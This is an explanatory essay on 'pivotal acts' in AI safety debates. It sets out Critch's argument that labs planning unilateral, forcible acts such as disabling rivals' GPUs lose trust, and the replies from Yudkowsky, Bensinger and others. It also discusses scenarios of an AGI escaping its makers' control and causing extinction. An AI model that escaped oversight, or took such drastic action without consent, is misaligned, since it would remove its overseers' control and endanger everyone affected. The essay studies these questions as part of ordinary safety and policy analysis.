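# How an exposed attempt at a pivotal act could cost AI safety groups their trust

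## Pivotal acts and what it means for one to be exposed

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single step, usually taken with the help of advanced AI, that makes humanity far more likely to come through the development of AI safely. The idea comes from people who think that an AI much more capable than humans would probably escape its makers' control and could kill everyone, and that more and more companies and governments will be able to build one. If they are right, one careful developer building its own system safely is not enough, because a careless developer could still cause the catastrophe a few months later.

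Some proposed steps would affect people who never agreed to them. For example, a lab that set out to disable its rivals' computers would be attacking companies and states, and if the plan became known, the lab might lose the trust of governments, competitors and the public. Groups that share its worries about AI might lose that trust too, even if they had no part in the plan. How serious this danger is depends partly on what counts as a pivotal act and partly on what outsiders find out.

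### A deliberately narrow term

*Pivotal act*, the usual reference for the term, is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory (the study of how to get an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The long timescale rules out achievements like curing cancer, which would do great good but would not change the danger from AI.

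The definition is narrow on purpose, because people have reasons to stretch it. For example, a funder who fears human extinction might offer grants for AI safety, and an applicant might prefer to write about truckers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles, since that paper is sure to get finished. The applicant can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each link holds, the paper is only a small contribution to an outcome with many other causes, while a pivotal act has to change the outcome more or less by itself.

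The same entry illustrates how large the change must be with a card game, in which a player deals through a deck where red aces are superintelligences that turn out well and black aces are ones that turn out badly. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not qualify.

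In one rather peaceful worked example on Arbital, an AI with restricted abilities builds a device for scanning human brains, and its operators use the device to run fifty human researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day in the outside world would give the researchers about 27 years to work. They might still fail to solve alignment, so this step alone would not save the world, but they would be working much faster than everyone they were racing. Arbital's other candidate pivotal acts include raising human intelligence well above its present maximum and using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage.

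Older texts need careful reading because "pivotal" has changed its meaning. It once covered disasters as well as successes, so an AI that wiped out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. Researchers repeatedly found that they lacked a short name for the successes alone, and since late 2021 they have used "pivotal act" only for good events.

A pivotal act does not, by definition, require force or secrecy. Uploading fifty researchers, for example, would destroy nobody's property. A commenter under a 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested that AI-driven propaganda might accomplish a pivotal act without military power and without angering governments, though a lab's reputation probably wouldn't survive the discovery of that either.

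The argument about trust mainly concerns pivotal acts that are both unilateral and forcible. An act is unilateral if the actor has neither the consent of the people affected nor the authority of a government or an agreement, and forcible if it destroys or disables what belongs to others. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues mainly against these acts and instead recommends a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each provide part of the protection.

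The standard example of a forcible act is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it famous. In a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, he described self-replicating nanomachines, released into the open air, that would melt every GPU on Earth and do nothing else. He did not recommend this, because machines that must work safely all over the planet would be needlessly hard to align, and he had another act in mind that would be easier. But that act was also politically unacceptable, so he used the GPU example to convey roughly how much power was needed. If anyone was outraged, he could truthfully say there was no plan to do it. Another commenter on Critch's post pointed out that melting the chips would not even be pivotal unless something also stopped factories from making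 more.

This makes the question of trust hard to judge. The public debate centers on melting GPUs, an example that Yudkowsky, its best-known user, disowns. He has not published the act he preferred, so nobody outside a small group can tell whether it would alarm governments more or less than melting GPUs would.

### Why one actor might have to end the danger

The case for pivotal acts rests on what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the time during which some project could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. MIRI (2017) made this case in a fundraising appeal by working backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a long, stable period to think about how to choose such a future well, since irreversible decisions made in a hurry are likely to be bad. They cannot have that period while the next AI project might kill them, so the acute risk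 period has to end first.

MIRI thought that ending this period would take some new technology. It thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to people's, on a small set of engineering tasks. Since every extra capability makes a system harder to align, MIRI thought the developers should aim for a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the abilities it needs to end the period.

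Yudkowsky told Ngo that, even in the best case, he expected only three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI. After that, he thought, so many would have it that one of them would destroy the world by turning up their AGI's intelligence. Somebody would have to do something drastic before then. He knew of nothing sufficient that people could already do without superintelligence, so the job would fall to whoever built AGI first.

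Ngo suggested a milder candidate, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering nanomachines. He thought it would make more sense to perform some other pivotal act first. On his view the less provocative act is technically riskier, which partly explains why people keep discussing forceful acts.

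The step from "somebody must end the acute risk period" to "one lab must do it, by force" is much weaker than the rest of the argument. MIRI acknowledged in 2017 that the developer might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration, and said in a footnote that less likely paths to a good outcome still deserved some of the world's resources. The argument also depends heavily on the window for acting being short. If governments could keep the number of capable actors small for decades, nobody would have to act in a rush or alone.

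MIRI's scenario involved secrecy, although secrecy is not part of the definition of a pivotal act. The project that ended the acute risk period was supposed to have strong operational security and closed research, along with trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

### What MIRI meant to do itself

MIRI, the organisation most often associated with pivotal acts, has changed its plans a great deal. From 2000 to 2006, its declared purpose on its tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A Friendly AI was a superhuman system with values good enough for people to leave the future in its hands. MIRI later narrowed its aim to a "task" AI, which would do one limited job to stabilise the world and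 leave the larger questions for afterwards. A participant in a recent discussion of this history put the change at around 2016, but was not very confident in the date.

MIRI has since stopped expecting technical work to arrive in time. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research, and that it would focus on informing policymakers and the public. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty for such a suspension, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed the idea in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide halt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which leaves enforcement to states acting under multinational agreements and does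 not endorse any lab acting alone.

People still dispute whether MIRI ever intended to perform a pivotal act itself. Wei Dai, who had argued since 2004 against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI, reopened the question in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai at first described the plan around 2013 as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered a plan to make technical progress, build up a research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would one day make the big decisions. Habryka saw a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is going to build very powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible, to use it for a pivotal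 act.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, took a position between the two. Taylor recalled discussions at MIRI of acts such as melting all GPUs. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. Taylor thought MIRI was at least advising others to think seriously about taking over the world with aligned AI. It was harder to know how far MIRI meant to do this itself, partly because it kept so much confidential. After these exchanges, Dai changed the wording to a "world-altering Friendly AI".

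Dai's reading seems stronger for the early years. Besides the tax form, it is supported by a video posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky describes the job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. Taylor also found a passage, which Dai added to the post, reporting that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a functional equivalent, as the creator of Friendly AI. The evidence about the later "task" AI is thinner and fits Habryka's reading at least as well. The 2017 appeal describes what MIRI expected somebody to do in a future that went well, and describes MIRI's own role as doing research and sharing it with leading developers. Habryka conceded that Dai's reading was plausible for the four or five years in which MIRI's research was confidential by default.

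Even colleagues could misunderstand each other on this point. In 2021 Taylor publicly recalled that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, frequently said that "we" must create a human emulation using nanotechnology designed by an AI. Soares replied that "we" had meant humanity and not MIRI, that this was only the best concrete idea available, and that every AGI team should be thinking about how its technology could end the acute risk period. Taylor answered that the account had never specified MIRI as the group that would act. A journalist or an intelligence officer with a leaked memo would probably be more likely than a colleague to misunderstand.

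### Intention, preparation, attempt

Exposure can mean that others learn of an intention or of preparations, or that they watch an attempt fail. These cases are worth distinguishing because an observer learns something different from each.

Someone who hears of an actor's intention learns what the actor thinks would be justified, usually under several conditions. One commenter under Dai's post wrote that, given a real and thoroughly checked solution to alignment and a sane and moral process for governing its use, it would be right to go ahead, even with "burn all the GPUs" or something similar. Dai pointed out that the commenter had signed a public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without broad scientific consensus and strong public support. The commenter answered that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be correct to get there first.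 A reader can find this sincere and still wonder how much the signature means. But the reader learns nothing about whether the commenter could carry out such an act, when they might do it, or whether the conditions will ever hold.

Preparations are harder to explain away. Suppose an investigator found a walled-off team inside a lab, computing power missing from the accounts, and a system trained to find and disable other people's data centres. The investigator would know that the lab had committed money and staff to the idea and hidden this, and could roughly estimate the lab's abilities. But the investigator still wouldn't know whether anyone had decided to go ahead, since organisations also plan for emergencies they hope never to face. Tight security and unpublished research would prove much less. MIRI wanted both from a project that would end the acute risk period, but any sensible lab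 also needs them to protect its models from theft.

A failed attempt leaves little doubt that somebody was willing to act, provided that outsiders can establish that a person gave the order. That may take time. If the attempt used an AI, the same damage could result from a decision by the lab's leaders or one employee, or from a system that had escaped the lab's control, and the lab would have strong reasons to favour whichever explanation harmed it least. By then there would be victims, and damage that a court could value in money. Observers would also have learned that the lab had misjudged its own abilities and acted without asking anyone's permission.

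No attempt at a pivotal act is publicly known. MIRI's history is about intentions, most of them old and some contested, so it cannot show how a government would treat a lab it caught preparing to act. The evidence on that is indirect: documented suspicions between developers, disputes over lesser conduct, and historical cases that only partly resemble a pivotal act. Evidence about one degree of exposure also may not apply to another, because people may care little about a rumoured intention but react violently to an attack on a data centre.

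## The argument that planning a unilateral act destroys trust

Andrew Critch argued in two 2022 posts that a lab would harm itself and others just by intending a forcible pivotal act, even if it never began preparing one. The posts were *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April) and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June). Critch was worried about an attitude he kept meeting in conversation, whereas Wei Dai objected to MIRI's plan.

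Critch heard this view mostly from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and the rationality community around LessWrong. Dozens had told him that the first lab to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's projects. Some were joking, and when he pressed them they said that of course they didn't want a lab to melt the chip factories. But at least a dozen were serious, and told him that AGI labs were bad, that shutting them down was the only moral thing to do, and that it wouldn't happen without force. Critch wanted people to cut down on the jokes too, because an outsider might not recognise one and could be really frightened.

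Critch counts an act as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, and using tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It also includes using an AI-generated media campaign to get competitors shut down by legal means, and demonstrating power and then demanding that competitors stop "or else". Critch's argument would therefore apply even to a lab that planned only the media campaign, though the lab might think of itself as peaceful.

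### What the intention does to a lab

The loss of trust starts with hiring, because a lab planning a unilateral pivotal act needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a very adversarial attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and to find it hard to work with them in good faith. Those institutions will notice and stop wanting to help the lab.

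He also expects distrust inside the lab. A small team can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, its members know each other less well, and people move between it and other institutions. Eventually a new hire says something that sounds like an outsider's opinion, and colleagues start to wonder who might turn against the plan. The team then gets along badly and becomes hard to manage.

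If the lab does build something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it. They joined to make a difference, and if they wait, competitors may shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash, which could raise the extinction risk the lab was founded to reduce.

The other harms come from how rival developers react. If one lab means to shut down all the rest, coming second is much worse than in an ordinary commercial race, because only the winner would keep some control over the future and be able to apply its own theories about how to make AI safe. Critch expects rivals to become more desperate and take more risks. For example, a company that had planned another six months of safety testing might decide that it didn't have time.

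Rivals would also be afraid. Critch thinks they would learn of the plan through staff turnover and other channels, and would conclude that the lab was willing to violate their property to get what it wanted. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an operation meant only to destroy hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. In June he added that they would fear the lab might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to perform a pivotal act of their own first. Rivals could have these fears without thinking the lab was malicious, as long as they doubted that it was as careful as it believed.

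Secrecy would prevent only some of these harms. Staff could distrust each other and act rashly in a lab that never leaked anything, and neighbouring institutions could tire of a hostile partner without knowing why it was hostile. But racing and fear require rivals to learn, or at least suspect, what the lab intends. These harms reach furthest beyond the lab, so exposure matters a great deal to the argument, even though part of it holds without exposure.

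Critch also said a technology company's chief executive would find it "quite unnerving" to employ and empower AGI developers willing to violate property laws and state boundaries. The executive would wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and try to deploy an AGI against the company in the name of the greater good. A company can't check everything its engineers do with its most valuable files, so it depends on them to respect its rights even when they think it is making a terrible mistake. People who would override a competitor's rights because the stakes were high enough might do the same to their employer.

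People who support a pivotal act would not necessarily act against their own lab. Someone might support an act ordered by the lab's leaders and be appalled at the idea of an employee acting alone. Soldiers similarly use force on orders, and their commanders don't usually expect them to turn it on their own side. But soldiers have laws and a chain of command that determine when force is allowed. A lab planning a unilateral act would be teaching its staff that high enough stakes justify ignoring the law, and it would have trouble explaining why they shouldn't apply the same reasoning to the lab's own rules.

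Critch predicts these harms but gives no example of a lab that suffered them. An example would have been hard to find, because by his account the successful labs of the time (he names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Their lack of interest is weak evidence for his view. It could mean that labs planning pivotal acts fail to attract staff and partners, but it could also mean that hardly anyone has tried to start such a lab, or that labs with such plans keep quiet about them.

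One commenter under the June post doubted that a lab's intentions would affect the race at all. The commenter argued that a lab with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the lab out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. The lab's earlier beliefs would then hardly matter, and since rivals could work this out too, they would have no reason to react to those beliefs. The commenter seems to expect too much of the rivals, who would have to believe that the AGI was aligned and that its idea of a good pivotal act would suit them. The lab would also spend years hiring and losing staff before it had any AGI to consult, and its rivals would form their opinion of it during those years.

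### Showing evidence to outsiders

Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act contains a mistake. He accepts its premise that there is a danger of a careless project building an unsafe AGI after the first group has built a safe one, but he rejects its conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

Supporters of the argument speak of the first group allowing other projects to continue, whereas Critch would speak of the world allowing it. This small change removes the assumption that stopping the other projects is the group's job. He argued that a lab with AGI doesn't have to use it directly against anybody. Well before it has AGI, the lab will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible or worrying. The outsiders can then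 help to bring in regulation. Critch still expected technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, so governments would not have to do everything. He objected to the assumption that one company would have to do all the work and make all the judgement calls, by force and at the last minute.

A lab can only persuade people this way if they trust it. Critch's own list of forcible methods includes a threat in which a lab shows what it can do and then tells competitors to stop. A demonstration of a frightening capability looks much like the first half of that threat. Officials who believed that the lab was only trying to inform them might respond by drafting a law. If they had already heard that the lab planned to disable its rivals, they might reasonably take the same demonstration as a warning to themselves. So a lab that plans a pivotal act as a fallback may make its attempts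 at persuasion more likely to fail.

Several readers objected that Critch had not found a fallacy. One wrote that the people he was criticising were much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act. This commenter argued that telling worried people that stopping AGI is a job for the United Nations does them little good if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed that advocating aggressive unilateral action had real downsides, but wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Another commenter guessed that many supporters of pivotal acts would admit that their own strategy would probably fail, but thought they considered regulation even less likely to work.

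These readers seem to be right that "fallacy" is too strong a word. The argument for a pivotal act is much stronger with the added premise that governments will not act in time, and whether they will is an empirical question. Critch's point still applies to people who never state that premise or never ask what evidence a lab might be able to show by then. He says that most of the people who meant what they said had not thought about this.

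Another comment on the April post, which Critch welcomed, described a trade-off in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. One person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's cooperation, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no special technology. The commenter thought neither case was plausible and that any realistic plan needs some of both abilities. The commenter also held that weaker and narrower AI systems are safer to align and test. Together these claims suggest that losing trust creates a danger Critch does not mention. A lab that nobody will cooperate with has to compensate with a more powerful AI, which is more likely to escape its control.

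### The pivotal process and its critics

Critch still thinks that humanity needs to become much safer. He calls such a large change a pivotal outcome, which either a pivotal act or a pivotal process could bring about.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. It also gains a network of emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that ruin electronics. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately did different parts, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. Critch admitted that the example needed much more detail, and asked readers to assume for the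 sake of argument that it would make the world safe.

Critch prefers the process for several reasons. It can happen piece by piece, so it doesn't change the whole world at once. It doesn't keep setting off "alarm bells" about people who want to transform the world on their own authority. And nobody has to fill a lab with developers who think like "villains", a word he borrows from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. He claims only that the process is a safer and more practical goal than a single act by a single institution. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it, since many institutions would first have to solve a lot of coordination problems.

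Critch quoted and agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that no act could be both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop every other AGI project. Critch took this as a reason why no single actor should try to stop the others, while Yudkowsky still thought that somebody had to.

Yudkowsky replied under the June post that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening plan until Critch described it more precisely. Another commenter, with a career in hardware and software systems, suspected that a non-nuclear pulse would still need an explosive warhead, so the system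 would in effect be firing missiles. The commenter asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

That question exposes a gap in the proposal. If ten allied countries and five companies build the system together, no single actor has imposed it, but a country outside the group still has not consented. It might find fifteen builders more alarming than one. A country that had joined the project and installed its own emitters would have much less to fear, because it would know what they did and could presumably switch them off. So a pivotal process protects trust among its participants but does little for others it affects. Critch's proposal still has an advantage, since its builders could invite more countries to join later, which a lab planning a surprise could not do.

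### From one lab to a whole community

Most of the harms Critch describes involve the lab that intends a pivotal act and its competitors. A commenter under the June post extended the argument to AI safety as a whole. If many people in the AI safety community advocate a pivotal act, the commenter wrote, others become less likely to trust that community and cooperate with it. To make AGI safe, the community must be able to influence how people develop it. That requires a cooperative relationship with decision makers, which planning a pivotal act works against.

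On this view, a community could lose trust because of what its members recommend, even if no lab had any such plan. The commenter offered no evidence, and probably few decision makers had heard the phrase "pivotal act" in 2022. Still, an official who meets three AI safety researchers and hears one of them say that labs ought to destroy each other's hardware may well trust the other two less.

Richard Ngo made a broader argument, without mentioning pivotal acts, in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a post he wrote in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI. He describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. The community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to shape the values that AI systems will have. It also prefers to give jobs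 and grants to people who share its worries, recruits students, and tries to stop others from releasing research and model weights (the files needed to run a model).

Ngo thought that the AI safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups did, though he wasn't accusing anyone of selfishness and pointed out that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. The community's members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power helps them bring about the ones they want. The community also concentrates on elites with similar motivations. And many of its members believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late, so somebody needs a central plan. That last belief is also a large part of the case for pivotal acts.

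The world, in Ngo's account, defends itself against people who seem to be gathering power. He listed several reactions that AI safety had already provoked:

- public criticism of developers who kept their models closed, and of the billionaires who fund the field
- press campaigns that treated AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values the systems would follow
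- a movement that wants faster progress and open-source AI

People often react this way whatever the motive. They look at what a policy would do to the balance of power, even when they have heard good arguments for it. Ngo considered this a useful habit, because people who want power often think up the arguments afterwards.

This suggests that good intentions would not protect a lab planning a pivotal act. If recruiting students and raising money are enough to make people suspicious, a plan to decide alone which AI projects may exist should make them far more suspicious. Ngo's evidence is thin, though. He named kinds of backlash without measuring them, and some surely had other causes, since many people support open-source AI for commercial or scientific reasons. He also warned that bad publicity is easy to overrate and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would. He thought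 the public already expects big companies to seek power.

Ngo later added a point that he thought might be the most important in practice. People who believe their job is to "ensure" a good outcome, or to find a plan "sufficient" for one, are likely to start controlling others who might otherwise be unreasonable enough to ruin the plan. The others resist, and the attempt backfires. The planners then grow more worried and try to get more control, which backfires too. Ngo advised against thinking this way unless you are the President of the United States, "and maybe not even then".

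This describes the search for a pivotal act rather well, since anyone looking for one wants a plan that works whether or not other people cooperate. Ngo wanted people to make contributions that would help if the wider world did cooperate, and he recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI or designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought it was becoming less important for decision makers to be worried about AI already, and more important for them to be competent enough to respond sensibly in a crisis. He expected more people to become worried and join the coalition as AI improved, unless the community drove them away first.

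A later review on LessWrong gave the post a score of zero and called it "basically irrelevant" to how AI safety should act. The reviewer did not dispute Ngo's facts, but argued that Ngo and many LessWrong users had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States once voters cared about it. The reviewer expected every increase in attention to bring more polarization unless there was electoral reform, such as proportional voting. Campaigners need some attention to get laws passed, so they face a trade-off that Ngo's advice does not resolve.

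If the reviewer is right, a safety group that behaves perfectly may still lose the trust of half the country. That somewhat weakens the case for good behaviour, because the group has less trust left to protect. But an exposed plot would still do harm, because it would prove the group's determined opponents right and might drive away its remaining supporters. The reviewer's point also doesn't affect Ngo's loop, since attempts at control can backfire whether or not the issue is partisan.

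### The argument as a chain

Together these claims suggest how a single plan could rule out cooperative approaches to AI safety. Neither Critch nor Ngo sets out the whole sequence, and they support some steps much better than others.

1. The plan becomes known. Critch argues for this in the case of an intention, which he expects departing staff, among others, to reveal. He does not discuss leaked preparations or failed attempts.
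2. Observers infer that the actor is willing to override other people. This is the center of Critch's argument, and both the rival developers and the unnerved chief executive make the inference. Ngo supports it from another direction, because he thinks that observers discount the actor's stated motives.
3. Distrust spreads to others who had no part in the plan. Critch says little about this. Ngo argues that people already react to the AI safety community as a group, but they are reacting to things that much of the community really does. The commenter under the June post comes closest, and was writing about advocacy.
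4. Governments crack down. Neither of them argues for this. Ngo's examples of backlash are criticism, hostile journalism and a rival movement, none of which involves the police or the courts. Critch worries mainly about competitors.
5. Cooperation closes. Critch argues that other institutions would stop working with the lab, and Ngo that clumsy attempts at control could spoil a growing coalition. It is an extension of both to say that states would then fail to agree on a treaty, or that regulators would stop listening to safety groups in general.

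Critch was writing about intentions and Ngo about fundraising, hiring and lobbying, so applying their arguments to a failed attempt extends them further. A failed attempt would probably strengthen several of the links, since it would settle most doubts about the lab's willingness to act and give governments a crime to prosecute. But distrust might spread less widely, because other safety groups could condemn the people responsible and point out that they themselves had no part in the crime. They would find it harder to distance themselves from an idea that their own members had been joking about for years.

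The later links also don't depend on all the earlier ones. A government could prosecute one lab without suspecting any other, and companies could refuse to share safety research with a lab they feared even if no government acted. So some cooperation might be lost even without a crackdown, which is the link with the least support from either writer.

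## The reply that a pivotal act may be worth the loss of trust

People who defend pivotal acts generally accept that an attempt would damage trust, but they doubt that this trust is so valuable. If governments and labs will cooperate too late to prevent a catastrophe, a lab gains little by staying on good terms with everyone until then.

### Why a mild act would not be enough

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In a passage that Critch quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wrote, "There are no pivotal weak acts". A weak act is a task so easy that an AI built for it would be too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky claimed that no such task would keep all other AGI projects from destroying the world a year later, unless people could already do it without AI.

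Yudkowsky argued that the people running the other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the lab that wants to stop them. If the lab's staff could overcome them unaided, they could do it today. Otherwise, they need a system that can work out things they couldn't, and such a system isn't weak. He compared it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively prevent it.

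Yudkowsky tested milder ideas by asking what would happen six months later. For example, a careful lab might have a language model post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab, whose leaders he considered openly scornful of AGI safety, from destroying the world. Even if the careful lab somehow stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. He thought voluntary restraint by the biggest companies would only delay the danger, since weaker and weaker actors would become able to build AGI as chips and algorithms improved.

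Yudkowsky thought every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for respectable public debate, and he did not expect that to change. But he was weighing outsiders' disapproval against near-certain extinction. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Anyone willing to accept that risk is unlikely to forgo a pivotal act to protect the reputation of AI safety groups.

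He also saw that an attempt would be conspicuous. An AI can learn many tasks by failing thousands of times in training. But it can't practise burning all the world's GPUs, "because people will notice", so the act would have to work more or less the first time.

The argument that no weak act exists seems fairly strong as long as the other projects stay as capable and determined as they are. But people can change their minds, and if the major governments wanted to stop AGI, fairly ordinary measures such as controlling chip factories might achieve a great deal without needing a superhuman AI to devise them. Yudkowsky has since called for a halt enforced by states. So the case for a forcible act also requires predicting that the people in charge won't be persuaded in time.

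The commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* was defending this forecast when they wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. As a criticism of Critch, this goes too far, because he had suggested, as the commenter acknowledged, that labs could win support for regulation by showing influential outsiders what their systems can do. The objection also applies to many supporters of pivotal acts, since "A lab should burn the GPUs" is not much of a plan either unless the speaker runs a lab. The same commenter pointed out that when people with little influence over AI labs urge them to act unilaterally, the talk may do harm without giving anyone advice they can do much with.

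A later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar conclusion even assuming that alignment goes well. It argues that without a pivotal act, many groups will get AGIs that can improve themselves. These groups would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does best by betraying the others. Whoever attacked first would probably win, by hiding and rapidly building up weapons and intelligence. The post therefore predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before anyone else catches up.

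The post describes a game played only once, in which a good reputation is worth nothing because there is no next round. This is probably true of a war between AGIs that ends in a day. But the labs and governments involved would have dealt with each other for years beforehand, when trust might help them agree never to start such a war.

### The cost of making the subject taboo

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied at length under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He was glad that Critch had brought up pivotal processes, but he objected to treating pivotal acts, and the people who thought some of them might be necessary, as shameful.

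Bensinger aimed his argument at readers who think a pivotal act probably won't be needed. Suppose such a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will need at least one. By making the idea harder to discuss, the reader gives up on survival in that 10% of cases in return for slightly better odds in the others. Bensinger thought such a reader should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity would be better prepared either way.

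This is only worthwhile if open discussion does little harm in the other 90% of cases. Suppose that where a pivotal act is needed, a well-prepared one has a 20% chance of working, and that stigma would remove this chance entirely. The stigma then lowers the overall chance of success by 2 percentage points (10% of 20%). Open support for pivotal acts would do just as much damage if it lowered the chance of successful cooperation in the remaining cases by a little over 2 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small loss of trust could cancel the benefit Bensinger describes.

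Bensinger also thought that Critch's claim that a process would be "safer" conflated two meanings. An action can be safer because it is less likely to cause harm itself, or because it makes harm from any source less likely. As an example, he wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned testing for the virus early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which reduced the harm that tests might do, but that the lack of tests did much more harm. He was mildly sceptical that refusing to attempt pivotal acts would make humanity safer from the labs that refused, and much more sceptical that it would make humanity safer overall.

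The distinction is useful, but Critch had not simply overlooked it. He wrote that a process was safer because of how labs and militaries would react to each other, which is a claim about consequences as well as the lab's own conduct. To establish that claim, he would have to answer Bensinger's example, in which a lab that renounces force might cause no harm and still leave everyone to die when a less careful lab finishes its own AGI.

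Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something prevented it, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. He favoured sane, non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field. But once a careful project was building and aligning its AGI, he thought every unnecessary partner or procedure made it more likely to finish too late or cut corners on safety. He also worried that plans with many participants would turn into design by committee, and that the added layers would make it harder to spot flaws in the step that was supposed to save the world.

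Critch expects rivals who fear a lab to speed up. A lab that acts alone avoids the delays of working with partners, but it may lose some of the time it saved if its rivals find out. Neither writer estimates how much time would be saved or lost, so it is hard to say which is larger.

Bensinger's other main argument was for candour. He thought humanity was in danger partly because people who discuss AGI hide their real opinions to sound normal. Since the hidden opinions all lean the same way, public debate makes the future look more ordinary than many experts privately expect. He wanted people to study pivotal acts openly, with scenarios, probabilities and fallback plans, and thought a lab was more likely to cause a disaster if it left the question to the last minute. He also proposed a less destructive act, in which a lab runs thousands of fast software copies of its best thinkers. The copies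 track AGI projects around the world and intervene only where something dangerous is about to happen.

Another forum post, *The thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff is quite a bad sign*, makes a similar complaint about effective altruists and rationalists. It argues that most LessWrong users would have found it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world, but that for years the community mostly avoided the next step in the reasoning, that one of the first groups would need a fast way to stop AGI from spreading.

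Candour is hard to combine with a unilateral act, however. Governments and rival labs can read any open discussion of which acts would be justified, and a lab can't surprise anyone with a plan it has published. But outsiders would probably forgive an openly debated idea more easily than a concealed one, because nobody would feel deceived. It also seems consistent to agree with Bensinger that researchers should study pivotal acts and with Critch that labs shouldn't intend to perform them. An official might not notice the difference, though, especially if the researchers and the lab's staff were friends.

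### Smooth change or a single step

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bensinger in the same discussion that looking for pivotal acts made people consider too few options, because it directed them towards sudden, powerful steps. As he understood the definition, it excluded a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously, as well as small changes that together altered how the whole field behaved.

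Kulveit thought the disagreement came from beliefs that people held before they considered any particular plan. He noticed that people who expect AI to improve in sudden jumps also tend to expect any rescue to come as one. He suspected that a general taste for sudden change led them to find arguments for both. People who think disaster is nearly certain also have more reason to gamble on an act with unpredictable effects, since they have less to lose.

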